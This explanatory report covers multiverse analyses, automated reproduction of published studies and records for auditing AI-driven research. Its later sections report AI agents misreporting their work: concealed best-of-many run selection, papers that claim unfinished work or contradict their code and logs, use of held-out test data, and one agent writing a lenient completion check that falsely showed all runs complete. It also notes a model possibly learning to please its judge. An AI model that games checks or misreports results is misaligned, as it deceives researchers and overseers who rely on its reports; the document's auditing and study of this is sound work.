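| Test | Absent pupils | Adjusted for earlier marks | Estimated gain | Significant |
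|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Kept | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| National | Dropped | Yes | 1.5 | No |
| National | Kept | No | 2.0 | No |
| National | Dropped | No | 3.0 | No |
| School's own | Kept | Yes | 4.5 | No |
| School's own | Dropped | Yes | 5.5 | Yes |
| School's own | Kept | No | 6.0 | Yes |
| School's own | Dropped | No | 7.0 | Yes |

All eight estimates are positive, but only three are significant. The choice of test matters most, since three of the four estimates from the school's own test are significant and none from the national test are. Readers of a paper that reported only the last row could not tell that the result depends on this choice.

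Analysts also have to choose which options to list. If pupils with better marks were more likely to sign up for tutoring, the unadjusted comparisons would be biased and should not be in the table. Without them, only one of four results is significant. Gao and Xiao therefore built a system in which one agent lists the options and another rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate. A third agent then runs the analyses and a fourth checks the code.

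They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. In nine of the ten, most specifications gave a result for the main outcome in the same direction as the published one. The share that also reached statistical significance ranged from zero to 78% across papers. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

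These figures do not show that most published research is fragile, because the ten papers were not a random sample and the system often calculated uncertainty more strictly than the original researchers had. Other researchers reported in October 2026 that few of the results they had reproduced were sensitive to the choice of analysis.

The share of significant specifications is also easy to mistake for the probability that a finding is true. All eight tutoring results use the same pupils, so an unrepresentative sample could skew all of them. In one run of *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 made this mistake. It accepted a claim because 94% of its variants were significant, although they reused the same participants and its own interval for the effect included zero. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*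 (2026) warns that automation could lose the nuance needed to interpret a multiverse analysis.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives, which they call the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 2% of the alternatives gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04. To estimate m-values for the immigration question, the researchers compared the human teams' results with those of 4,392 AI-generated specifications that had passed review, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. If the human results had been typical draws from the AI-generated ones, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

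Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people use good methods that the agents seldom try, since about a fifth of the human specifications used methods absent from the AI collection. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the researchers chose an unusual analysis, though it may be the best one.

A multiverse analysis by AI can also vary from run to run. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 306 papers with directional claims, but its system analysed each paper once and a single AI auditor rated the options. The study acknowledges that different agents might have produced different lists of options. Most of the papers were also probably in the models' training data, so the models may have reproduced published criticisms instead of finding the weak points themselves.

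### Whether vague instructions explain the spread

One objection to these experiments is that they reveal more about the prompts than about the AI analysts. Cui and Alexander accept that their instructions may have lacked detail, and one of Gao and Xiao's results strongly supports the objection. Their agents had to estimate how trading volume in a large investment fund changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. The agents were answering different questions, and both answers can be right because the share price rose.

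Where the question was clearer, agents from different companies agreed closely. The median Claude agent and the median Codex agent both found that the fund's quoted spread (the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell) had fallen by 6.2% a year.

More detailed instructions can remove much of the spread in AI analysts' results. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the published method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. The fixed plans in the quantum study had a similar effect.

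But specifying the quantity to estimate is not always enough to produce agreement. Bertran and colleagues specified it in all three of their main tasks and still found wide disagreement. Miao and colleagues also specified it in advance and found a gap between agents with opposing beliefs.

Real instructions are often vague too. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce an earlier paper on immigration and found that four decisions about the sample appeared only in the original code. Different reasonable guesses about these decisions changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. Scientists will seldom give an AI analyst more detailed instructions than a published paper contains.

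A full specification moves the choice of method from the AI analyst to the person who writes the prompt, but it does not settle which method is right.

### Whether many runs count as many analysts

A hundred runs of one model are much less informative than analyses by a hundred independent researchers. 87% of Gao and Xiao's Sonnet agents used one family of statistics to measure how efficient the market in the fund was, while every Opus agent used another. All 150 agents fitted the same basic kind of trend, and none tried an approach that 58% of the human teams had used, though the wording of the task may have encouraged this. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex's specifications resembled each other much more than the human teams' did, but Claude Code's were about as varied as the human teams'.

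A standard formula shows how quickly shared habits reduce the value of extra runs. If any two runs' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n runs is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. Another 900 runs would barely change it.

Researchers should not treat the runs as votes, because the result would depend on which company's model they had used. Only 60 of Gao and Xiao's 150 Claude agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents. Most of the Claude agents would therefore report that volume had risen, while most of the Codex agents would probably report that it had fallen.

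Letting the agents see each other's work does not solve the problem. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and many switched methods. Of those that had measured volume in dollars, 87% changed to shares, but 68% of those that had used shares changed to dollars. The spread shrank sharply within some families of measures, but the agents seemed to be copying the reports instead of working out which method was better.

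A multiverse analysis does not need independent analysts, because its purpose is to find defensible alternatives, not to count how many agents choose each one. If a single run finds a sound specification that reverses the conclusion, that matters even if the other 99 runs miss it. Every run could still miss a defensible alternative. Using models from several companies should help, and so should asking a specialist in the field to add to the list of specifications before anyone sees the results.

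## Re-running published studies, by hand and with AI

Defensible analyses can disagree, so a published result needs checking. The most direct check is to repeat the analysis on the same data. People have long done this by hand, but it takes so much time that few studies are checked. AI agents can now attempt thousands of these checks, though someone still has to work out what each mismatch means.

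### Thirty highly cited AI papers

AI research should be easy to re-run, since most of its experiments take place on computers. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tested this in a 2025 conference paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, using the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight papers that needed new data or special hardware, then spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without asking the original researchers for help.

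| What the original researchers shared | Papers | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team reproduced at least part of 86% of the papers with code and data, but only 33% of those with data alone. The sample is small, and if sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways. But it is easy to see how code could help, since 12 of the papers described their implementation ambiguously and code can resolve such ambiguities.

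The team defined success generously. They counted each method run on each dataset as one experiment, and called a paper a full success if every experiment they completed agreed with the original. For one of the six full successes, they completed only one of ten experiments. A partial success needed only one experiment to agree. One such paper contained 68 experiments, and the team completed about eight, one of which agreed with the original.

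Papers that described their data poorly often failed to reproduce. In five papers the dataset described did not match the version online, and in four the researchers had not explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. Poorly documented code was not associated with failure, and Gundersen and colleagues conclude that untidy code is fine as long as researchers share it. This conclusion seems less secure, because a checker can find faults in code only when there is code to read, and six of the seven papers with code succeeded. All four papers with unspecified random seeds also succeeded, but this is little evidence that seeds are unimportant.

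The paper's subtitle calls it a replication study, but it tested reproducibility by the National Academies' definitions because the team used the original datasets. However, they had to write the code themselves for 15 papers.

Success rates are higher in fields where journals enforce data sharing. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised re-runs of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. According to a summary in *Nature*, more than 85% were reproducible, and 72% of the significant results stayed significant and in the same direction in robustness checks. About 25% of the articles contained non-trivial coding errors, so at least one article in ten must have been reproducible despite such errors. Brodeur and colleagues warn that their sample over-represents studies with public data, and that the rates may be an upper limit.

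### What the AI gets and what it must work out

Early attempts to hand this work to AI did poorly. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce social-science results. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse than teams that used it as an assistant, and the assisted teams did no better than those without AI. The experiment used models that are now old.

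The easiest task is to run the original researchers' code on their data. The AI has to find the files, install the right software, run the code and match the outputs to the numbers in the paper. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a system that does this for political science and applied it to a sample of 384 studies from three leading journals. In a set of 92 studies that all used the same statistical method, the system succeeded with 87%. Xu and Yang traced the failures to incomplete materials, not to unstable calculations.

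Without the code, the AI must rebuild the analysis from a description that may not mention which records the researchers dropped or how they coded a variable. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) give their agents the data and a summary of the methods, but hide the code, the results and the paper itself. The agents write their own code to calculate the hidden results. A program then compares their results with the published tables cell by cell, and a further step traces the cause of each discrepancy.

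Kohler and colleagues tested the system on 48 papers that people had already reproduced. Since the published numbers can be recovered, a mismatch probably comes from the agent or from a gap in the description.

### How close is a match

When the AI runs the original code, the results should usually match the published ones exactly. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) classifies a re-run as exact, approximate (the same sign and within 10%) or failed. The original researchers' code gave exactly the published value in 279 of 301 cases.

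Rewritten code seldom agrees to the last digit, so researchers set a tolerance. This can be a percentage of the published number, or a fixed distance on a common scale such as Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and tutored pupils score 4 points more on average than others, d is 0.4. The two kinds of tolerance can lead to different conclusions, as these invented results show.

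| Published d | Re-run d | Within 5% | Within 0.05 | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.57 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.03 | −0.01 | No | Yes | No |

A fixed distance is strict for large effects and lenient for small ones. In the last row, it accepts a re-run that found an effect in the opposite direction. A percentage, by contrast, can reject a trivial difference when the published number is close to zero. The loosest rule requires only that the conclusion be the same.

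### 180 studies without the original code

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) applied several of these rules to one set of results. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a dataset and a one-sentence claim from each of 180 studies in fields such as psychology, economics and political science. Claude wrote and ran its own code in five separate runs per study. The researchers averaged the five effect sizes and took a majority vote on the conclusion. For 11 studies, no run gave a usable effect size.

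For 82 of the remaining studies, they could compare the AI with people who had analysed the same studies for an earlier project.

| Agreement with the published result | AI, all 169 studies | AI, 82 studies | People, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |

This does not show that the AI was a better analyst, because the people were free to choose their own defensible methods, whereas the AI was instructed to follow the methods section. The AI's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the people's. Also, an analyst who always said yes would score 100% in the last row, because every claim asserted an effect that the original study had reported.

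Judging by the gap between the first two columns, the AI came within 0.05 on only about 9% of the other 87 studies. Holtdirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Most of the 82 studies had their original data, but for some of the rest the AI had to analyse data from a later replication attempt. If the effect was smaller in the new data, even a perfect analysis would have missed the published number.

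Despite its title, the project mixes three tests. With the original data, it tests something between reproducibility and robustness, because the AI made some of the choices itself, and with new data it tests replicability. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how many social-science results are reproducible.

Hiding the methods section made almost no difference. The AI still came within 0.05 on 24% of studies, and on 22% when it was given only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model relies mainly on the claim and the structure of the dataset. If so, it may not follow a paper's methods very closely even when it has them. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, did somewhat better with the full paper, coming within 0.05 on 34% and 31% of studies respectively.

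### 4,452 economics packages

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, worked on a much larger scale and gave the AI the original code. They downloaded every available package of data and code for articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals, 4,452 in all. Their system re-ran the calculations and compared the output with the published numbers. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. (Schwartz did the work as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.)

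An article is listed if it has even one discrepancy, including in an appendix, so the list does not show that 78% of the articles are wrong. Suppose an article contains 300 numbers and each has a 1-in-200 chance of a flag, whether from a misprint, a rounding difference or a mistake by the AI. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro do not divide the 3,460 by severity in their summary of results, or report how many a person has confirmed. They describe the work as ongoing and say they correct the system as they learn from individual cases.

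A smaller exercise gives some idea of how serious such flags tend to be. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then checked for serious errors. This produced 4,158 flags, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Reviewing a paper is different from re-running its code, so the proportions may not be the same for re-runs.

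The economists also tested robustness by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, dropping a single unit, such as one country, changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change would be alarming in a paper's main result, but an estimate close to zero can easily double. For example, if an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.10 becomes 0.05, it has risen by 150%, yet neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

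Re-running these packages tests reproducibility, and removing data tests robustness. Neither tests replicability.

### Changing one choice at a time

In the third project, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for choices that could overturn a conclusion. They used 20 published studies of a large US cancer registry and first tested reproducibility. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol read each paper, wrote new code and tried to reproduce 2,190 claims, such as the average age at diagnosis of one cancer. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the error was at most 5%. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims overall, ranging from 53% in a study of cervical cancer to over 99% in one of bone cancer.

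The researchers then tested robustness on the 579 findings for which the agent had reproduced every claim. One system listed up to 20 choices behind each paper's findings, proposed defensible alternatives and changed only one choice at a time. The researchers ran this system with four models and also asked two coding agents to look for weak points directly, so each paper had six AI analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the consequences from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a main conclusion needed a major qualification, lost support or was reversed.

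At least one analyst raised such a flag against 55 of the 579 findings, or 9.5%. A co-author with medical expertise then examined ten of the high-scoring cases:

- In two cases, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice. One had added 3,974 records to a study of bone cancer, which changed the population under study.
- Seven cases led only to limited qualifications. For example, one paper had treated non-significant results as showing no link between cancers, but it already contained caveats about this.
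- One case remains open. A paper attributed a rise in melanomas of the head and neck mainly to the nasal cavity, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between nasal and other sites.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these papers are highly robust to the alternatives tested. The evidence suggests they are right, but ten cases is a small sample. If the ten were a random sample and the open case proved real, the 95% interval for the share of high-scoring cases that are real would run from under 1% to about 45%. The test also left out the 322 findings that the agent had not fully reproduced, where weak analyses might be more common.

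### Training an AI for the task

Developers can also train a model to re-create results. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the AI has an hour to reproduce a hidden figure from one of the papers, running a smaller version of the experiment if the full one would take too long.

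A smaller version of the experiment cannot match the original point by point, so another AI scores each attempt on how closely the figure resembles the hidden one, whether the experiment tests the paper's claim, and whether the agent cheated. These scores served as the reward for training Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. Faraday scored higher on 60% of the test tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working without it.

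Since Faraday learned from this kind of judge, it might partly have learned to produce work that such a judge rates highly. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but in cases where the judge had already rated it higher. The task, which the paper calls replication, is mostly a form of reproduction, in which the agent rebuilds the original experiment under tighter limits.

### False alarms

Readers can often infer little about the original researchers from a mismatch. Liu and colleagues classified the 420 claims that their agent had failed to reproduce and found that most of the failures came from problems with the data.

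| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 |
| Agent's mistakes | 48 |
| Analysis not fully described in the paper | 47 |
| Substitutes for unavailable software | 28 |
| Cause unclear | 26 |
| Suspected mistakes in extracting or scoring the claim | 20 |

The registry has released new versions since many of the papers appeared, and one of those versions removed the Detroit area. Most of the 420 apparent errors, and perhaps almost all, were not errors in the papers.

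Better models find more of the real errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on research papers with errors in known locations. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. But the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are, as with the diagnostic model.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 published results are wrong, and a checker catches 99% of wrong results but also flags 5% of correct ones. It will raise about 20 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 29% of its alarms will be correct. If 200 of the results were wrong, the same checker would raise 198 correct alarms and 40 false ones, and 83% would be correct. A checker that works well when errors are common can therefore waste a lot of time on false alarms when errors are rare.

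One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several analysts agree. In the cancer study, 41 of the 55 flagged findings were flagged by only one of the six analysts, so requiring two would have cut the list to 14. The researchers prefer to see the 41 as evidence that different models detect different problems. Both readings are possible, but the cases they describe in detail offer a small hint that agreement is informative. In the melanoma paper, which contains the open case, both flagged findings had flags from at least two analysts. In the papers behind the bone cancer and caveat examples, all eight flagged findings had a flag from only one. Even so, agreement isn't proof, because different models often have the same tendencies.

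Holtdirk and colleagues warn that researchers may tailor submissions to pass automated checks without improving the analysis. They recommend using AI as a first pass before expert judgement.

### When the AI already knows the answer

Some matches are also less reassuring than they look. An agent that knows the published number from the paper, its training data or the internet can copy it, or try different analyses until one produces it.

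The paper is the easiest source to control. Kohler and colleagues withheld the entire paper. Holtdirk and colleagues left the results visible in their main test and told the agent not to copy them. They read through its reasoning and found no signs of copying, and the agent did almost as well when given only the abstract. But an abstract usually reveals the direction of the effect, so the abstract-only result is better evidence that the agent didn't copy effect sizes than that it didn't copy conclusions.

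To test for contamination, the researchers gave the model each paper's reference and claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. It reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published one, so simple recall probably does not explain the matches. They acknowledge that a model trained on text about a study could still be more likely to choose the same analysis.

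The risk is probably greater for famous papers, and some of the cancer studies have over a thousand citations. When two AI agents investigated the same research questions independently, none of their 39 comparable reports contradicted a paper's central conclusion, but the agents may have already known those conclusions. The Faraday tasks also use well-known papers and allow internet access, so an agent could still find a figure that was removed from the PDF. The judge for those tasks reads the record of each attempt and can mark down cheating.

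Researchers could test for this more directly by secretly reversing the outcome for half of the participants. A correct analysis of the altered data should no longer give the published effect, so an agent that still reported it would not be getting its answer from the data.

### What a successful re-run leaves untested

Even an honest and exact match tests only the steps between the data and the result. Nearly all the articles that Brodeur and colleagues checked came with data that the original researchers had already cleaned. A re-run that starts from cleaned data cannot detect whether someone deleted the wrong records during cleaning, or whether the data were invented, since invented data will still give the published numbers. Leakage can also remain in a re-run, as it did when Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the civil war studies.

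Re-running a study also reproduces flaws in its design. Suppose a study uses cancer records to compare patients who had surgery with patients who did not, and surgeons operated mainly on people who were otherwise healthy. The surgical patients will live longer even if the operation does nothing, and re-running the code will reproduce this misleading advantage. Adjusting for age and cancer stage may not remove it, because a registry may have no record of patients' general health. An AI that proposes alternative analyses has the same limitation, because it can vary only what the dataset contains.

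AI can check more of a study if it starts from the underlying databases instead of the researchers' own files. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro describe a 2026 project in which Muravyev used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles this way, which can expose mistakes in how the researchers prepared their data. Muravyev then re-estimated 1,005 of the results on data from after the original study period, which is much closer to a replication. Later data may well reveal that an original result was a coincidence, but they will probably contain any lasting flaw in the original design, like the surgeons' choice of patients.

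## Records and audits that let others check an AI-driven analysis

Someone who re-runs a study can check only what the original researchers kept. If the researchers saved the final script but not the prompt behind it, or reported one analysis and deleted nine others, the prompt and the deleted analyses can't be checked. Records matter even more when an AI did the analysis, because a colleague can't go back to it a year later to find out why it dropped some of the rows.

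An auditor, meaning anyone who checks the work from outside, needs to be able to do four things:

1. Identify the inputs, including the exact data, model and prompt.
2. Re-run the steps.
3. Trace each reported number to the output it came from.
4. See which alternatives the analyst tried and dropped.

Together these records give a result's provenance, the history of which data, code, model, settings and decisions produced it.

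### Identifying the inputs

*Scientific American* and Axios reported one study's claim that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that the result was bogus because of leakage. Readers could not have detected the leakage from the accuracy figure alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who write that newsletter, designed model info sheets to expose such problems. Researchers must explain on the sheet how they separated the training data from the test data, why each predictor is legitimate, and why the test cases resemble the ones their claim is about. For the civil war study, the team would have had to explain how they filled in missing values. A reviewer might then have noticed that they had processed the training and test data together.

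The REFORMS checklist, which nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on, is broader because its 32 items also cover errors of interpretation. Papers on clinical prediction models, for example, often claim that a model is ready for use without evidence that it works outside the conditions it was tested in. Others never define exactly what the model predicts.

The American Geophysical Union, a society for Earth and space scientists, facilitated a set of principles for using AI in its fields. In *Ethical and Responsible Use of AI/ML*, Stall, Cervone and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to look for bias in how they collected their data and to state what a model is for and where it should not be used. Under these principles, a tornado model trained on eyewitness reports should carry a warning about sparsely populated areas. The principles also call for "sufficient guidance" on algorithms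 and training data for others to confirm the findings, but the researcher has to judge what is sufficient.

For a language model, the inputs include all the text that the software sends, which can differ from what the researcher typed, as the date in the Llama prompts showed. Researchers can also record a hash of each data file, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash, so an auditor can tell whether two people analysed the same version. Hashes would have been useful in the re-run of the cancer studies, where missing or revised data caused most of the mismatches. A hash shows only that a file has changed, so researchers should keep the old version too.

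### Re-running the steps

Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos (2024), in *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research*, describe four mechanisms that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) adopted:

- **Reproducibility checklists**, which everyone who submits an article must fill in.
- **Structured abstracts**, which the journal encourages and which state an article's objectives, methods and results under separate headings.
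- **Reproducibility badges** for articles that meet certain criteria.
- **Reproducibility reports**, which anyone can submit about any article in the journal.

The part of the checklist on computational experiments covers whether the code is public, how the researchers set random seeds, what hardware and software they used, and how many runs each result is based on. Knowing the number of runs could help readers spot a score that came from the best of ten seeds. The reports address the difficulty researchers have in publishing what they learn from repeating other people's work. Because of this difficulty, readers of the original article may never learn that a re-run failed.

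Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. Code sharing at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from under 50% of papers in 2018 to nearly 75% in 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist. Submissions rose by 40% in the same year, so the extra work does not seem to have put many people off. There was no comparison group, and code sharing may have been growing anyway. Still, any increase caused by the checklist would be valuable, because the studies with shared code in Gundersen's later test of 22 papers were much easier to reproduce.

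Even when code is shared, the same script may give a different number two years later because a software library has changed a default setting between versions. Researchers can prevent this with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library, or a container, which packages the libraries and other system files with the code. A container does not control which type of chip runs the code, and it cannot include a model that runs on a company's servers. A study that relies on such a model should therefore include the model's saved outputs.

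### Tracing each number to an output

Some checks require only the paper. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in psychology papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used it to check roughly a quarter of a million p-values. Around half of the papers contained one or more that did not match their other statistics. The GRIM test looks for impossible averages. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 has to be a mistake. Neither test can detect a plausible number that came from the wrong analysis.

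To catch that, an auditor needs a link from the number to its source. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard called PROV for describing such links. It has three basic elements:

- An **entity** is a thing, such as a data file or a table of results.
- An **activity** uses entities and produces new ones, as a regression does.
- An **agent** is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

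A PROV record might show that an AI model, acting on behalf of a named researcher, ran a regression on the third version of the cleaned data to produce the results table. If the team later corrects the data but forgets to update the table, software can flag the outdated link without interpreting the science. RO-Crate, a standard for packaging research, stores the files with a machine-readable description of each one and how they are related.

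Both standards predate AI agents that plan their own work, and researchers are now proposing additions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 design by Yin and colleagues in which an agent would log each step and connect it to the claims in its paper. Yin and colleagues sketched a program to compare the log with the claims but did not build it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a research package with four layers: the hypotheses and reasoning, the code with all its parameters, the evidence, and a graph of the agent's steps.

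*Symposium* (2026) keeps a research community's history separate from the AI systems that write to it. This seems sensible because the record may have to outlast several generations of models.

### Seeing what the analyst tried and dropped

Tracing a reported number to the exact output that produced it may not reveal that there were thirty other outputs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a study by the research group Epoch AI. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that the selection was deliberate. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this improper selection. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) also lists selection after the fact among four faults in two open-source research systems.

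An auditor of an AI-driven analysis needs the full transcript, with every prompt, reply, command and output, including the failed attempts. Some teams already publish theirs. Chung, Du and Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, released all their agents' raw dialogues, along with the proofs and the code that verifies the results. A mathematician can verify such results without reading the dialogues, but the transcript matters more in data analysis because no program can confirm that dropping a group of patients was the right choice.

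A model's explanation in a transcript may not describe how it made a choice, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, so an auditor should give more weight to the commands and outputs than to the stated reasons. A transcript also covers only one session. If a researcher runs an agent ten times and publishes only the best run, even a complete transcript of that run won't show readers that it was selected from ten.

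Preregistration can reveal when a researcher has reported only some of the runs of an AI analysis. Before seeing any results, the researcher deposits a dated plan that names the model, the full prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. If the plan specifies ten runs and the researcher shares one transcript, an auditor can ask for the other nine. The provider may withdraw the model before the data arrive, so the plan should also say how the team will choose a replacement. Committing to a prompt before the model exists, as in the labelling experiment with seven manipulated configurations, gives stronger protection, but the researcher has to wait for the model to be released.

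### A decision record in place of a disclosure

Most researchers who report using AI do so in a sentence or two. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and Trattner argues that a short record kept during the work would let others check those choices.

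The closing declaration of *Beyond fabrication* states that the researchers used Claude for, among other things, a "consistency review of annotation labels", but only the methods section gives enough detail to judge the label changes that followed. An AI assistant found four labels that conflicted with the written rules, and one annotator then changed them. This raised a standard measure of agreement between the two annotators from 0.75 to 0.89. The second annotator had already chosen the new label independently in all four cases, so the changes look justified.

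One experiment in *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) produced 4,632 files, too many for the researchers to check by hand. The paper has a table of every step that involved AI, including the writing. For each step, the table lists the family of models used, who checked the work and to what extent, which record supports it, and what the human authors verified themselves.

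A decision record for a data analysis can be short. The one below is for an invented study in which a clinic sent text reminders to 2,000 randomly chosen patients out of 4,000, and an AI analyst compared how many in each group missed their appointments.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | How much do text reminders change the share of patients who miss an appointment? |
| Data | appointments.csv, version 2, 4,000 rows, fingerprint beginning 9f3c. Available on request because it contains patients' details |
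| Model | Model X, snapshot of August 14, 2026. The file prompt.txt has the full text sent to it |
| Software | Container clinic-1.2, random seed 7 |
| Plan | Deposited on September 28, before the data arrived. It did not say how to treat rescheduled appointments |
| Runs | Three. Run 1 stopped with a software error. Runs 2 and 3 gave the same estimate. All three transcripts are in the archive |
| Result | 12% missed with a reminder and 15% without, a difference of −3.0 points (95% interval −5.1 to −0.9). Source: results.csv, row 1, from step 4 of analysis.py |
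| Alternative dropped | Leaving out 300 rescheduled appointments: −2.5 points (−4.7 to −0.2) |
| Who decided, and when | The model left them out. J. Smith put them back after seeing both estimates, because a reminder can prompt a patient to reschedule |
| Human checks | J. Smith read analysis.py and compared 20 rows with the clinic's system. Nobody checked the code for the chart |
| Answerable | J. Smith |

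The record shows that a person overruled the model and chose the larger estimate after seeing both, which the usual disclosure ("We used Model X to assist with data analysis") would leave out. There was a good reason for the choice, because 200 of the rescheduled patients had received a reminder and only 100 had not, so leaving out the rescheduled patients would make the groups less comparable. A sceptical auditor can also see that the choice made little difference.

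Whoever keeps such a record should write each entry when they make the decision. Someone who reconstructs the record afterwards already knows which choices helped the result and may misremember why they made them.

### An audit of 135 AI-written papers

The best evidence on what an audit finds comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up ideas to 15 of their own papers, and these ideas became the benchmark's 15 tasks. One task was to measure how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine AI agents attempted every task, and each submission had to include a paper, the code and the logs. The agents had no time limit and could revise their work up to five times.

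An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then read each submission four times and checked it against a detailed list of conditions. It found integrity failures in 114 of the 135 submissions, and many had more than one.

| Failure | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
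| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it is compared with | 15 |
| The code contains a fixed result that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions. These included a dated plan written before the test, a log for each random seed and a list of attempted work. Only one submission was both honest and complete, but it fell short of the scientist's standard for other reasons.

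The instructions had stated all of these conditions in advance, which suggests that giving an agent a checklist may not be enough. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check that took its list from that program instead of the original plan, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

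Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 passed it on four, while six of the nine agents did not pass it on any paper.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the same 135 submissions to see what kind of errors these were. The judge's notes contain many claims that were wrong but close, such as 400 reported rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten reported random seeds when the agent ran nine.

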